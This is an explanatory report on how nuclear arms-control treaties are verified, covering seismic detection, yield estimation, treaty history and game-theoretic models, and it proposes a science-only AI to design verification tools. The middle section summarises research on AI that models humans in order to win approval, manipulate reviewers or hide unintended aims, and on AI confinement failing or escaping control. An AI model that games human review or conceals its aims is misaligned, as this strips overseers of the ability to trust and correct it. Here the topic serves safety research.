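# Verification technology and the cost of cooperation: the historical record and the case for a science-only AI

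## Verification, enforcement and the idea of a science-only AI

A seismometer can detect an underground nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but it cannot prevent one. Arms control, the practice by which rival states agree to limit their weapons, has always faced this limitation. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) negotiated most of the major nuclear agreements, and neither side would take the other's word that it was keeping them. Verification technology is the set of instruments that let each side check, such as seismometers, reconnaissance satellites, detectors for traces of nuclear material and tamper-proof cameras inside nuclear plants.

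### Where the seismometer's work ends

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy of a nuclear explosion, measured in tonnes or kilotons of TNT. Monitoring means collecting data about what a party to an agreement is doing, for example by recording tremors from the other side's test site. Verification means judging from that data whether the party is complying. When a station records a tremor, a seismologist has to work out whether an earthquake or an explosion caused it and, if it was an explosion, how large it was. Then somebody has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a breach.

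SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a process that becomes less technical as it moves from gathering data to analysing it and then to judging whether an event was a violation. Most often, the book argues, the best that experts can offer at that last stage is a probability. One example is SALT II, a 1979 missile treaty that the United States never ratified. The treaty forbade either side to modify a long-range missile so that its throw-weight, the load it can carry, changed by more than 5 per cent. The methods of the time might have detected a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. Governments also have to weigh missed violations against false alarms. Ignoring weak signals means missing small violations, but a government that acts on every signal will eventually accuse its rival of a nuclear test that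 was really an earthquake.

Politicians make the final evaluation. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, calls it "essentially a political, rather than technical, process" because leaders must weigh ambiguous evidence and decide how much risk it implies.

If the government concludes that its rival broke the 150-kiloton limit, its response is a matter of enforcement, in which the seismometer has no part. SIPRI's list of possible responses ranges from ignoring the incident, perhaps to protect an intelligence source, through quiet diplomacy and public accusation, to retaliation and abandoning the treaty. SIPRI treats the response as separate from verification, while the Congressional Research Service calls it "resolution" and counts it as the last component of a "verification regime". SIPRI's distinction is more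 useful here because, under the broader definition, a regime can sound strong while depending on a willingness to act that instruments cannot provide.

The value of verification still depends partly on enforcement. The United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. By this standard, good detection gives a government time to respond, which is of little use if it lacks the means or the will to do so.

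Verification also depends on who owns the instrument and where it is. A US seismometer in Alaska that registers a Soviet test belongs to what diplomats call national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, used without the other side's help. The same seismometer in a sealed box on Soviet soil, sending its data home by satellite, is a co-operative measure, because Moscow has to let it in. On-site inspection requires still more access, since foreign or international inspectors visit a state's facilities. It has always caused the most argument, because access that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that help an enemy.

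The United States and Russia would run their satellites with or without a treaty because they want the intelligence anyway, whereas inspectors have a right of entry only while an agreement gives them one. Even national technical means depend on a little tolerance from the states being monitored. Many treaties forbid the parties to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them, and SIPRI points out that a state willing to bear the costs can interfere with or fool any monitoring technique, however remote.

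### The agreements

Eight agreements, most of them between Washington and Moscow, supply the bulk of the evidence on what verification technology has done.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties could check it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | National technical means only | In force |
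| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Capped launchers for long-range land-based and submarine-based missiles | National technical means, with a ban on interference | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Restricted each side's defences against missiles to two sites, later one | National technical means, with a ban on interference | Ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew |
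| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | National technical means; after a 1990 protocol, also on-site measurement of larger tests | Entered into force in 1990; renews itself every five years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, data exchange and on-site inspection, including a permanent watch outside missile plants | Ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
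| START, 1991 | Cut each side to 6,000 strategic warheads (by the treaty's counting rules) on 1,600 missiles and bombers | National technical means, data exchange, shared missile-test data and on-site inspection | Expired on 5 December 2009 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | Bans all nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of seismic and other stations; on-site inspection once the treaty is in force | Never in force; the United States and China are among the states yet to ratify |
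| New START, 2010 | Capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | National technical means, data exchange and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

The checks have grown more intrusive over time. A 1985 SIPRI book noted this trend before inspectors had entered any Soviet missile base under the INF Treaty. It also noted that the draft treaties with the most thorough checks were still unsigned, and that Western governments usually said this was because the checks were not good enough. Governments wanted more verification than was available, or at least some of them found that a convenient reason not to sign.

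New START shows that a treaty's limits can remain in force after its inspections stop. In the treaty's first eleven months, according to the Congressional Research Service, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia and Russia 17 in the United States, and the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further in 2022. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), that left both countries relying largely on their own intelligence while the limits still stood.

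When New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), an arms-control podcast episode, discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Six months later, the two governments were not discussing a successor, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian daily Kommersant. Washington wants China in any new deal, and Beijing, with a much smaller arsenal, is reluctant. In November, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a statement contains no number to check. Satellites could still see Russian missile silos as well on 6 February, after the treaty expired, as they had on 4 February.

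### The science-only AI

Scientists and engineers had to invent every instrument in the table's third column, and many of the problems were hard. This need for invention connects verification to science-only AI, a proposed kind of system that nobody has built. It would be competent in science and engineering, but its makers would keep it from modelling people or itself. Modelling a person here means representing how they think well enough to predict what will please them, what they will believe and what they will overlook.

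Kumar and Garrabrant make the case for leaving people out in a post titled *Thoughts on Human Models*. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and MIRI announced their argument in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019). They imagine an advanced AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its engineers first test it on made-up cities, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting figures. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the engineers should trust these designs.

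Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how well a design's appeal indicates its quality depends on what the AI knows about its judges. An AI that knows about tunnels and timetables but nothing about people cannot aim at approval, so a design that looks good is decent evidence of a design that is good. An AI with an accurate model of human approval might produce the same impressive plan because the plan works or because plans like it win people over, and the engineers cannot easily tell which. Their review is then no longer an independent check on the design. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this AI to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high score reveals less about what the student knows.

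Their other main worry is mistakes in the system itself. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", they write. If a programming error gives a system unintended aims, knowledge of human blind spots helps it hide its activity much more than knowledge of soil mechanics does. They add that a system that predicts people may end up containing agent-like parts, because people are agents, though they think this raises the risk only slightly.

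They do not claim the argument is decisive, and they concede that keeping out information about people is hard. A task involving a transit system, for example, carries information about passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. The main counterargument is that if people supervise how an AI reasons, the AI will tend to learn about its supervisors, so a strict ban on modelling people might also rule out a kind of supervision that makes AI safer.

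In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger turned the idea into a rough design he called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in those fields and use transparency tools, which examine what goes on inside a trained model, to check that its reasoning stayed within those problems. Hubinger reasoned that without a detailed model of human behaviour, the system would be far less able to trick anyone.

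He expected that the best STEM AIs, pushed to the limit, would probably pursue goals that put them at odds with people, so the design is safe only if the confinement holds. The confinement could fail even if a model considers only its assigned problems, because it might create another model that considers other things.

### How Scientist AI differs

The best-known related proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Despite the similar names, the two designs remove different things from an AI system.

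Bengio and his co-authors break dangerous agency into intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose a risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would remove most of the danger. Scientist AI removes goals and nearly all affordances. One component generates theories that would explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. The system outputs only that estimate, but its intelligence may cover any subject, including people. A science-only AI instead limits intelligence by restricting what the system knows, and Hubinger's version leaves open whether the system has goals.

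*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the 2025 paper on Scientist AI never defined the scope of the system's world model, which might therefore include human social and mental life. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is clearer. It describes a predictor that models other agents' planning and deception and forecasts what they will do, but has no preference about the outcome.

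Because Scientist AI would understand people, it could estimate whether another AI's proposed action would hurt someone. Its designers want to use it as a guardrail in this way, but they warn that the same understanding would let a malicious user have it write propaganda to influence an election. A science-only AI that worked as intended could not be used for either purpose.

Both remain proposals. The 2026 paper proves that, under its assumptions, training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor, but one essential step, sorting raw text into established facts and mere claims, so far exists only as a list of requirements. In September, LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany and described the system as still in development. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose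 and learn about humans from enormous quantities of human writing, whereas a science-only AI would have to do without that knowledge.

### What such a system would be for

Advocates of a science-only AI have to answer a question that Kumar and Garrabrant raised: how would an AI's mastery of theorem proving, or of manufacturing with atomic precision, lead to a better future? A science-only AI could not persuade a parliament, broker a treaty or run a ministry. Any good it did would depend on people choosing to build what it had designed, and on how they used it.

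Most inventions can be put to many uses. A new material, for example, can go into bridges or missiles. But the main use of a verification tool is to let people make agreements they would otherwise refuse, and an AI that cannot bring people to agree could still design one. This is the basis for the claim that building such tools would be the most valuable work a science-only AI could do. The claim depends considerably on how often in the past rivals who wanted a deal went without one because neither could check on the other, and how often they had other reasons.

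## How better detection makes an agreement possible

Two governments can both want fewer weapons and still fail to sign an agreement. Economists have long studied this kind of failure, mostly in ordinary markets. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that people who harm each other can often bargain to a good outcome without an authority to force them. The political scientist Robert Keohane illustrates the idea in *After Hegemony*, a 1984 book about cooperation between states, with a paint factory whose soot lands on a laundry's washing. Moving the drying indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, while stopping the soot would cost the factory $10,000. Even if the factory has every right to pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off.

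Coase's argument assumes clear legal rights, perfect information and costless bargaining. Keohane observes that world politics meets none of these conditions, so states will often miss agreements that would have benefited all of them. He gives the most weight to unequal information, which he illustrates with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A buyer who cannot tell a sound used car from a defective one will pay only a discounted price. The owner of a sound car refuses to sell at that price, so a sale that both people wanted never happens. An arms treaty faces the same problem, because each government knows far more about its own weapons factories than its rival does.

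Keohane explained why states build institutions, such as the rules of world trade, which give every member roughly the same information. A seismometer or a satellite can also help give states the same information.

### What cooperating with a rival costs

A government that signs an arms treaty runs the risk that the other side will cheat. If it lets foreign inspectors in, it may give away military secrets. It also has to pay for sensors, inspectors and analysts.

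The financial cost of monitoring usually matters least. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat it as negligible beside the cost of arming, which came to about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016. They concede that very expensive monitoring could prevent a deal but suspect that this seldom happens.

Technology can lower each of these costs. A more sensitive sensor makes cheating riskier, a cheap satellite saves money, and an instrument that reveals only whether a weapon is of a banned type protects secrets. But a tool that lowers one cost can raise another. A sharp camera inside a rival's missile plant, for example, would make cheating riskier but also expose secrets. Technology also doesn't resolve the dispute that made the two states rivals.

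Most theories attribute arms races to the fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that wants its rival to believe it can open its territory to that rival. With enough access, the rival would see any cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other. They build a mathematical model to explain why states so rarely offer that access.

### An agreement monitored from outside

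The model has two states. State A monitors and state B may arm. In each round, they bargain over how to divide something they both want, such as territory or influence.

In each round, A can make B an offer or take costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it can also invest secretly in new weapons. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it, and A has to make B better offers from then on because B has become more dangerous. If it fails, B has to try again in a later round, and A may still receive a signal that B tried.

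Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or responds by arming or going to war. All of these outcomes waste resources. Under a deal, B does not arm, and A offers B a larger share than it otherwise would. If A catches B cheating, both go back to behaving as they would have without a deal. A cannot threaten anything worse, because B would not believe a threat that A had no interest in carrying out.

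Coe and Vaynman call the agreement a closed deal if B gives A no help with monitoring, so that A relies on its spies, satellites and other remote sensors. A closed deal can work if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values a benefit next round compared with the same benefit now | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one round of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
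| τ | Detection probability: the chance that A notices an attempt to arm | To be found |
| S | Surplus: what the deal saves the two states between them | 1 |
| k | What one round of arming costs B | 0.05 |
| W − V | W is the value of B's position once it has armed, and V its value after A has caught it and ended the deal | 4 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance that arming succeeds times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks. S is the most that A could afford to pay for B's good behaviour, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that B loses S, either because its arming succeeds and becomes obvious (λ) or because it fails and A notices (τ(1 − λ)). δ appears on both sides because rewards and punishments arrive a round later.

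With the invented numbers in the table, B's temptation to cheat is 0.33. Suppose A's sensors detect 15 per cent of attempts. B then risks only about 0.22, so it would cheat, and A, knowing this, offers no deal. If a better sensor raised detection to 35 per cent, B would risk about 0.39 and would keep the deal. The risk equals the temptation at a detection probability of about 27 per cent.

In this example, raising a sensor's chance of detection from 5 to 25 per cent, or from 35 to 95, would not change whether an agreement is possible. An improvement matters only if it moves detection from below the required minimum to above it. The value of a new instrument is therefore hard to judge without knowing how close the two states already were to a deal.

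If B becomes better at building weapons, so that each round of arming succeeds with probability 0.2 and nothing else changes, the minimum detection probability rises to about 68 per cent. According to Coe and Vaynman, nuclear expertise has this effect because an expert state can build a bomb before anyone responds.

Negotiators can lower the minimum detection rate without new technology. Cheating on a limit of a hundred warheads changes the balance of power less than cheating on a total ban. If a looser limit cut W − V from 4 to 3, A would need to notice only about 16 per cent of attempts. With a deal that saved the two states twice as much, A would need to notice only about 8 per cent.

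A weapon's physical form also affects whether an agreement is possible. Battleships take years to build and are easy to recognize, which helped make the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s possible without inspectors. A cyber weapon, by contrast, looks like any other software. Coe and Vaynman also count the 1972 SALT I agreement as a deal that satellites made possible.

### Letting inspectors in

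When A's own sensors aren't good enough, B can help by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or handing over data. Coe and Vaynman call this an open deal. It must pass the same test as a closed deal, but with the higher detection probability that B's help provides.

The agreement also has to keep both states secure. Inspectors who come to count missiles may notice where the guards stand or how badly the army maintains its trucks. If A learns enough from inspecting B, it may do better by attacking or outbuilding B than by keeping the agreement. B can also leave the agreement by expelling the inspectors and then arming openly. The agreement can survive only if the sum of what A could gain by exploiting its access and what B could gain by leaving is no greater than what the two states have to share.

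So there must be enough monitoring for A to rely on B, but not so much that B cannot rely on A. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency–security trade-off.

Suppose everything in dispute is worth 20 in total, and a war would leave 15 to A and 4 to B and destroy 1. A detects 15 per cent of attempts by itself and needs inspectors to detect more. If every ten extra points of detection shift 0.1 of the value of a war from B to A, a deal works at any detection probability between about 29 and 80 per cent. If they shift 0.4, A needs a detection probability of at least 37 per cent but B cannot safely allow more than about 31, so no level of monitoring will satisfy both states.

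The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to visit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium used in nuclear bombs, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and happens in a few large plants, whereas weapons work is small, quick and easy to pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors checking for weapons work would therefore need access to many military bases. Inspections also pose less risk to a country with a free press and civilian companies running the relevant plants than to a secretive country whose army runs everything.

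So a state may refuse inspectors even if it has no banned weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix shows that without a deal, B keeps its territory closed only to protect its position in a conflict, since A already knows that B will arm. They similarly interpret Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before the 2003 war as an attempt to protect Saddam Hussein from a coup. If they are right, a government that takes every refusal as proof of banned weapons will sometimes be badly wrong.

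### Can rivals always make a deal?

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except whether B was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. B would lose nothing by allowing inspections, A would see any cheating immediately, and both would save the cost of an arms race. A deal would be possible even if detection were imperfect.

For anyone hoping to invent better verification tools, this is very encouraging. But it depends on assumptions that real governments do not always meet.

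In the model, monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman write that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results qualitatively. It can still change the numbers a great deal. Suppose that in the first example 5 per cent of rounds bring a false alarm and that any alarm ends the deal permanently. The deal will then probably collapse eventually even if nobody cheats, which cuts its expected value from 1 to about 0.51. B therefore has less to lose by cheating, and the minimum detection probability needed to deter it rises from 27 per cent to about 70. In practice a government can investigate an alarm before it retaliates, which would reduce the damage.

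Even with excellent instruments, investigation will not always settle whether a rival has cheated. The game theorist Barry O'Neill (1991) shows why with a simple model in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*. Suppose a poor system catches half of all violations, raises false alarms 10 per cent of the time and deters so badly that the rival cheats half the time. The chance that an alarm is genuine is about 83 per cent. Now suppose a better system catches 90 per cent of violations, halves the false alarm rate and deters so well that the rival cheats only one time in fifty. The chance that an alarm is genuine falls to about 27 per cent. American officials wanted verification systems that gave unambiguous evidence about Soviet behaviour, but O'Neill argued that a more ambiguous system might serve them better.

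Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that each round is short, so B can do little arming before A reacts. In reality, a round lasts as long as a government takes to notice, argue and act, and a longer round gives B a better chance of finishing its weapon. In the first example, if that chance exceeds about 26 per cent per round, even a sensor that never misses cannot support a deal.

Michael Gleason, a space-policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a US nonprofit, uses the INF Treaty to illustrate how long governments can take to respond to a suspected violation. The United States raised concerns about Russian compliance in 2013, judged Russia to be in violation in 2014, and withdrew in 2019. A faster sensor would have shortened that process only slightly.

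Finally, the model treats each state as a single decision-maker that wants a deal whenever it would benefit from one. Yet by Coe and Vaynman's own account, Soviet leaders in the 1980s decided that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Some governments also blame verification problems when they refuse a deal for other reasons. Gleason describes how the Reagan administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons largely because they might also have restricted the space-based missile defences it wanted. It did not want to publicise this reason, so it said that nobody could verify such limits.

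Coe and Vaynman reply to arguments from domestic politics that hawks can block treaties only because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak to reassure them. That is probably true of some hawks, but it does not fit the anti-satellite case, in which the administration used verification as an excuse and would still have objected if verification had been perfect. SIPRI's 1985 book on verification likewise warned that political attitudes to verification are likely to change with "political shifts" elsewhere.

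### The older inspection games

Mathematicians had been working on verification for decades before Coe and Vaynman, mostly using inspection games. *Inspection games in arms control* defines these as mathematical models of an inspector checking whether someone is meeting a legal obligation they may have an interest in breaking. The games largely take the inspector's access for granted and help decide how to use it.

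In a simple model, a cheat gains 1 if the inspector misses the violation and loses 3 if the inspector finds it. The expected gain from cheating falls to zero when the chance of being caught reaches 25 per cent. An inspector whose instrument has a 50 per cent chance of finding a violation during a visit therefore has to visit half the time, while one whose instrument has a 90 per cent chance needs to visit only about 28 per cent of the time. The better instrument reduces the number of visits without changing the chance of catching a cheat.

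The economist Donald Wittman found a similar result in a fuller analysis, *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (1989). One of the several "paradoxes of information" he lists is that states will use verification technology less often as it improves. A tool that inspectors rarely use may therefore still be effective.

Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that A knows exactly how much B would gain by cheating. In *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991), the inspector has to judge noisy evidence without being sure what the other side wants, which is closer to Washington's position with Moscow.

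Coe and Vaynman object that this earlier work, in which they include Wittman and a 1994 article by the mathematician Marc Kilgour, took imperfect detection as given. It therefore did not ask why states do not allow more detection, and it overlooked the trade-off. The criticism is fair, but the two approaches are more compatible than it suggests. If every visit exposes secrets, an instrument that allows inspectors to come half as often should also ease the trade-off.

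### Three questions about a new tool

Coe and Vaynman (2019) said little about how monitoring technology affects the trade-off. Vaynman addressed this in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which offers three questions to ask about any new tool.

Better detection technology makes closed deals possible in more cases if it improves monitoring from outside. The treaty itself brings the monitored state no new danger, since satellites would observe it anyway.

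Monitoring technology gives a state what Vaynman calls demonstrable control when the state can control what it reveals and prove that it has done so. A host can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, but cannot control everywhere the inspector looks or find out what they remember by searching their notebook. A fixed camera gives the host more control, since both sides can agree where it points and how sharp its pictures are. But the host also needs to know that the camera does only what the other side claims, and proving this may require the other side to reveal how it works. An old, familiar device may therefore be more acceptable than a new, more advanced one.

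Concealment tools can make agreements harder or easier, depending on what they hide. A tool that hides treaty violations makes agreements harder because the other side will demand more access, while one that hides only unrelated secrets makes them easier. Vaynman suspects that most inventions will help to hide both.

She applies the questions to four technologies.

| Technology | Monitoring from outside | Demonstrable control | Concealment | Effect on agreements |
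|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | Cheap, frequent pictures of wide areas | Seldom an issue, as nobody enters the country | Harder to hide violations, though a state that knows what satellites see can build better decoys | More likely |
| Drones | Sharp pictures, but the other side may shoot them down | Poor, because a drone can leave its agreed route | Little direct effect | More likely if used from outside, less likely as part of agreed inspections |
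| Artificial intelligence | Faster analysis, with unpredictable mistakes | Very poor, because the monitored state cannot tell what the software will work out | Fake images and decoys help to hide violations | Less likely |
| 3D printing of weapon parts | Harder if a state can quickly rebuild scrapped weapons, easier if spies can hack the printers | Good, because digital files can show what a printer made | Small, movable production helps to hide violations | Mixed |

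Her pessimism about artificial intelligence rests partly on errors that image-recognition software made at the time, such as mistaking a sloth for a racing car after someone altered a few pixels. That part of her argument may weaken as the software improves, but her point about control does not depend on errors. A government that lets inspectors photograph a factory has some idea of what a human analyst could learn from the pictures, but much less idea of what a powerful program could learn by combining them with many other sources. This becomes harder to predict as programs improve.

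Vaynman expects inspections to keep relying mainly on cameras and human observers, because both sides understand which secrets these methods can and cannot expose. She recommends that rivals develop newer tools together from the start, as American and Soviet scientists sometimes did during the Cold War, so that each side knows what the equipment contains.

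## How seismic monitoring detects and identifies a nuclear test

The chance of detecting an underground nuclear test depends mainly on the size of the explosion. Seismologists around the world would notice a test of 150 kilotons within minutes and agree on what it was. A test of a few tonnes might go unnoticed, or its tremor might look much like a mine blast or a small earthquake.

### From the explosion to a point on the map

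An underground explosion squeezes the surrounding rock and sends out several kinds of wave. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior. The fastest are P waves, which push and pull the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. S waves shake the rock from side to side and move at a little over half the speed of P waves. Surface waves travel along the ground and arrive last, as a slow roll with about 20 seconds between crests.

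A seismometer records all of these on top of constant background noise from wind, sea waves and traffic. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the standard detection software compares the average strength of the ground motion over a short time with its average over a longer one. The software registers a signal when the ratio passes a set level.

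Many stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres. Software shifts their recordings in time so that a wave from one direction lines up, then adds the recordings together. The signal grows while the noise partly cancels out. In theory, sensitivity increases with the square root of the number of seismometers, so 16 are four times as sensitive as one.

In 1994 the Norwegian array NORESS recorded a Chinese nuclear test at Lop Nur, more than 5,000 km away, at 1,231 times the noise level. Mykkeltveit (1994) estimated that the array could have detected an event about 2.5 magnitude units smaller. Each whole unit of magnitude means a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so such an event would have produced waves about 300 times smaller.

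Seismologists locate an event by finding the place, depth and starting time that best fit the arrival times of its waves at different stations. A single array can give a rough position. The delay between P and S waves indicates the distance, and the order in which the wave crosses the seismometers indicates the direction. At 720 km, the S waves arrive about 70 seconds after the P waves, and a five-degree error in direction moves the estimated position by about 60 km.

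Locations remain uncertain even with many stations. At 10:38 UTC on 22 June 2020, an earthquake of about magnitude 4 shook northern Xinjiang, in western China. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC 2020) located it from arrivals at 17 stations, nearly all on one side of it. Its 95 per cent confidence zone for the true position extended 22 km either way from the centre in one direction but only 3 km in the other. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which is preparing to verify the 1996 treaty, used 19 arrivals and put the earthquake about 43 km further west.

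### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Depth rules out many earthquakes. They can start hundreds of kilometres down, but the deepest hole ever drilled reaches about 12 km, so an event 30 km down is not a nuclear test. Seismologists can estimate depth from P waves that travel up from the source, reflect off the surface and reach the station after the direct wave. The longer the delay, the deeper the source. A shallow event might be a test, a mine blast or one of the many shallow earthquakes.

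Seismologists also compare two kinds of magnitude. They calculate body-wave magnitude from P waves that vibrate about once a second, and surface-wave magnitude from the slower vibrations that arrive later. An explosion lasts a fraction of a second and acts on a small volume of rock. An earthquake with P waves of the same strength usually breaks a larger area over a longer time, which puts more energy into slow vibrations. An explosion's surface-wave magnitude is therefore often about one unit below its body-wave magnitude, while an earthquake's two magnitudes are closer together.

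This comparison works well for large events. The surface waves of small events are too weak to detect above the noise. North Korea's first tests also produced stronger surface waves than seismologists expected, which put the tests close to the line between explosions and earthquakes.

For small events, the ratio of P waves to S waves is more useful. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, which mostly compresses it and creates strong P waves. In an earthquake, one block of rock slides past another, and this shearing creates strong S waves. Explosions also generate some S waves, because rock cracks unevenly and some P waves turn into S waves where they cross from one layer of rock into another.

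The rock along the way also weakens the two kinds of wave by different amounts, so seismologists compare their ratio with the ratios from known earthquakes and explosions on a similar path. Between 2010 and 2019, American laboratories set off a series of chemical explosions in Nevada, the Source Physics Experiments, to learn how to tell explosions from earthquakes more reliably. Popular Science's *How an underground explosion in Nevada will help the US* describes a later chemical explosion, in October 2023, that registered magnitude 1.7.

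Seismologists can compare an event's whole waveform with old recordings, where those exist. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near the Lop Nur test site. According to *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022), the event's waves at stations in central Asia resembled those of earlier local earthquakes more than those of China's nuclear tests.

### From magnitude to yield

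Seismologists estimate yield with a relation of the form

m = a + b·log₁₀(Y)

where m is the body-wave magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b are numbers fitted to explosions of known size. For the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan, Frode Ringdal and two colleagues published in 1992 the values a = 4.45 and b = 0.75. An explosion ten times as large thus adds only 0.75 to the magnitude, because larger explosions put a growing share of their energy into waves slower than those that seismologists use to measure it.

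North Korea's largest test, on 3 September 2017, had a body-wave magnitude (mb) of about 6.1 by the CTBTO's measurements. The formula mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(Y), where Y is the yield in kilotons, gives a yield of about 160 kilotons.

A formula for the American test site in Nevada, with a = 3.92 and b = 0.81, gives about 490 kilotons for the same magnitude. The estimates differ because the hot upper mantle under Nevada absorbs much of the energy in P waves, so it takes a larger explosion there to produce a given magnitude at distant stations. Eastern Kazakhstan lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves much better. North Korea's site is more like the Kazakh one, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

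The depth of the explosion and the rock immediately around it also affect the result. Dry, porous rock passes on less energy than hard or wet rock, and the weight of the rock above a deep explosion weakens the P waves. North Korea fired its 2017 test deep under a mountain, and the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR later put the yield at about 250 kilotons, where South Korea's government had estimated 50. An uncertainty of a factor of two or more is normal for a country that has never published the yields of its tests.

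### The International Monitoring System

The CTBT's negotiators planned a worldwide network of 337 facilities, the International Monitoring System, which uses four technologies.

| Technology | Planned stations | What the stations record |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Vibrations in the ground, the main evidence of underground tests |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
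| Radionuclide | 80, plus 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases such as xenon |

Fifty of the seismic stations are primary stations that send data continuously. The rest mainly help refine estimates of an event's location and size. The CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities by February 2026 (CTBTO, 2026).

The treaty's negotiators aimed for a network that could reliably detect underground explosions above one kiloton, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from SWP, a German foreign-policy institute. As the CTBTO added stations and improved its analysis, the threshold fell. Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, said in February 2026 that the system could identify events consistent with a nuclear test of about 500 tonnes or more.

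Kitov's count of earthquakes suggests how detection falls off near that limit. The number of earthquakes normally rises steadily as magnitude falls. In the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin for the region around Lop Nur, which lists more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025, this pattern holds down to about magnitude 4. Below that, the bulletin misses more and more of the real events. A 500-tonne explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2 by the Kazakh formula and about 3.7 by the Nevada formula.

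So the 500-tonne figure is an approximate limit on identification, and it varies by region. Stations often detect much smaller events without providing enough data to identify the cause.

Member states, not the CTBTO, decide whether a state has broken the treaty. The treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on any event to them and makes no provision for calculating yields (Osugi, 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*).

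### What better software can add

Waveform cross-correlation uses the recording of a known event as a template and searches the data for signals with a similar shape. Two events close together produce similar recordings at the same station because their waves pass through the same rock. Unlike a detector that looks only for a jump in ground motion, this method can find a signal too weak to stand out from the noise. Kitov estimates that it lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten.

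Kitov (2016) reported in *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* that the method detected a magnitude 2.1 aftershock of North Korea's September 2016 test with only two arrays, one in Russia and one in South Korea. But for stations at regional distances, the event that supplied the template can be no more than several kilometres from the one being detected.

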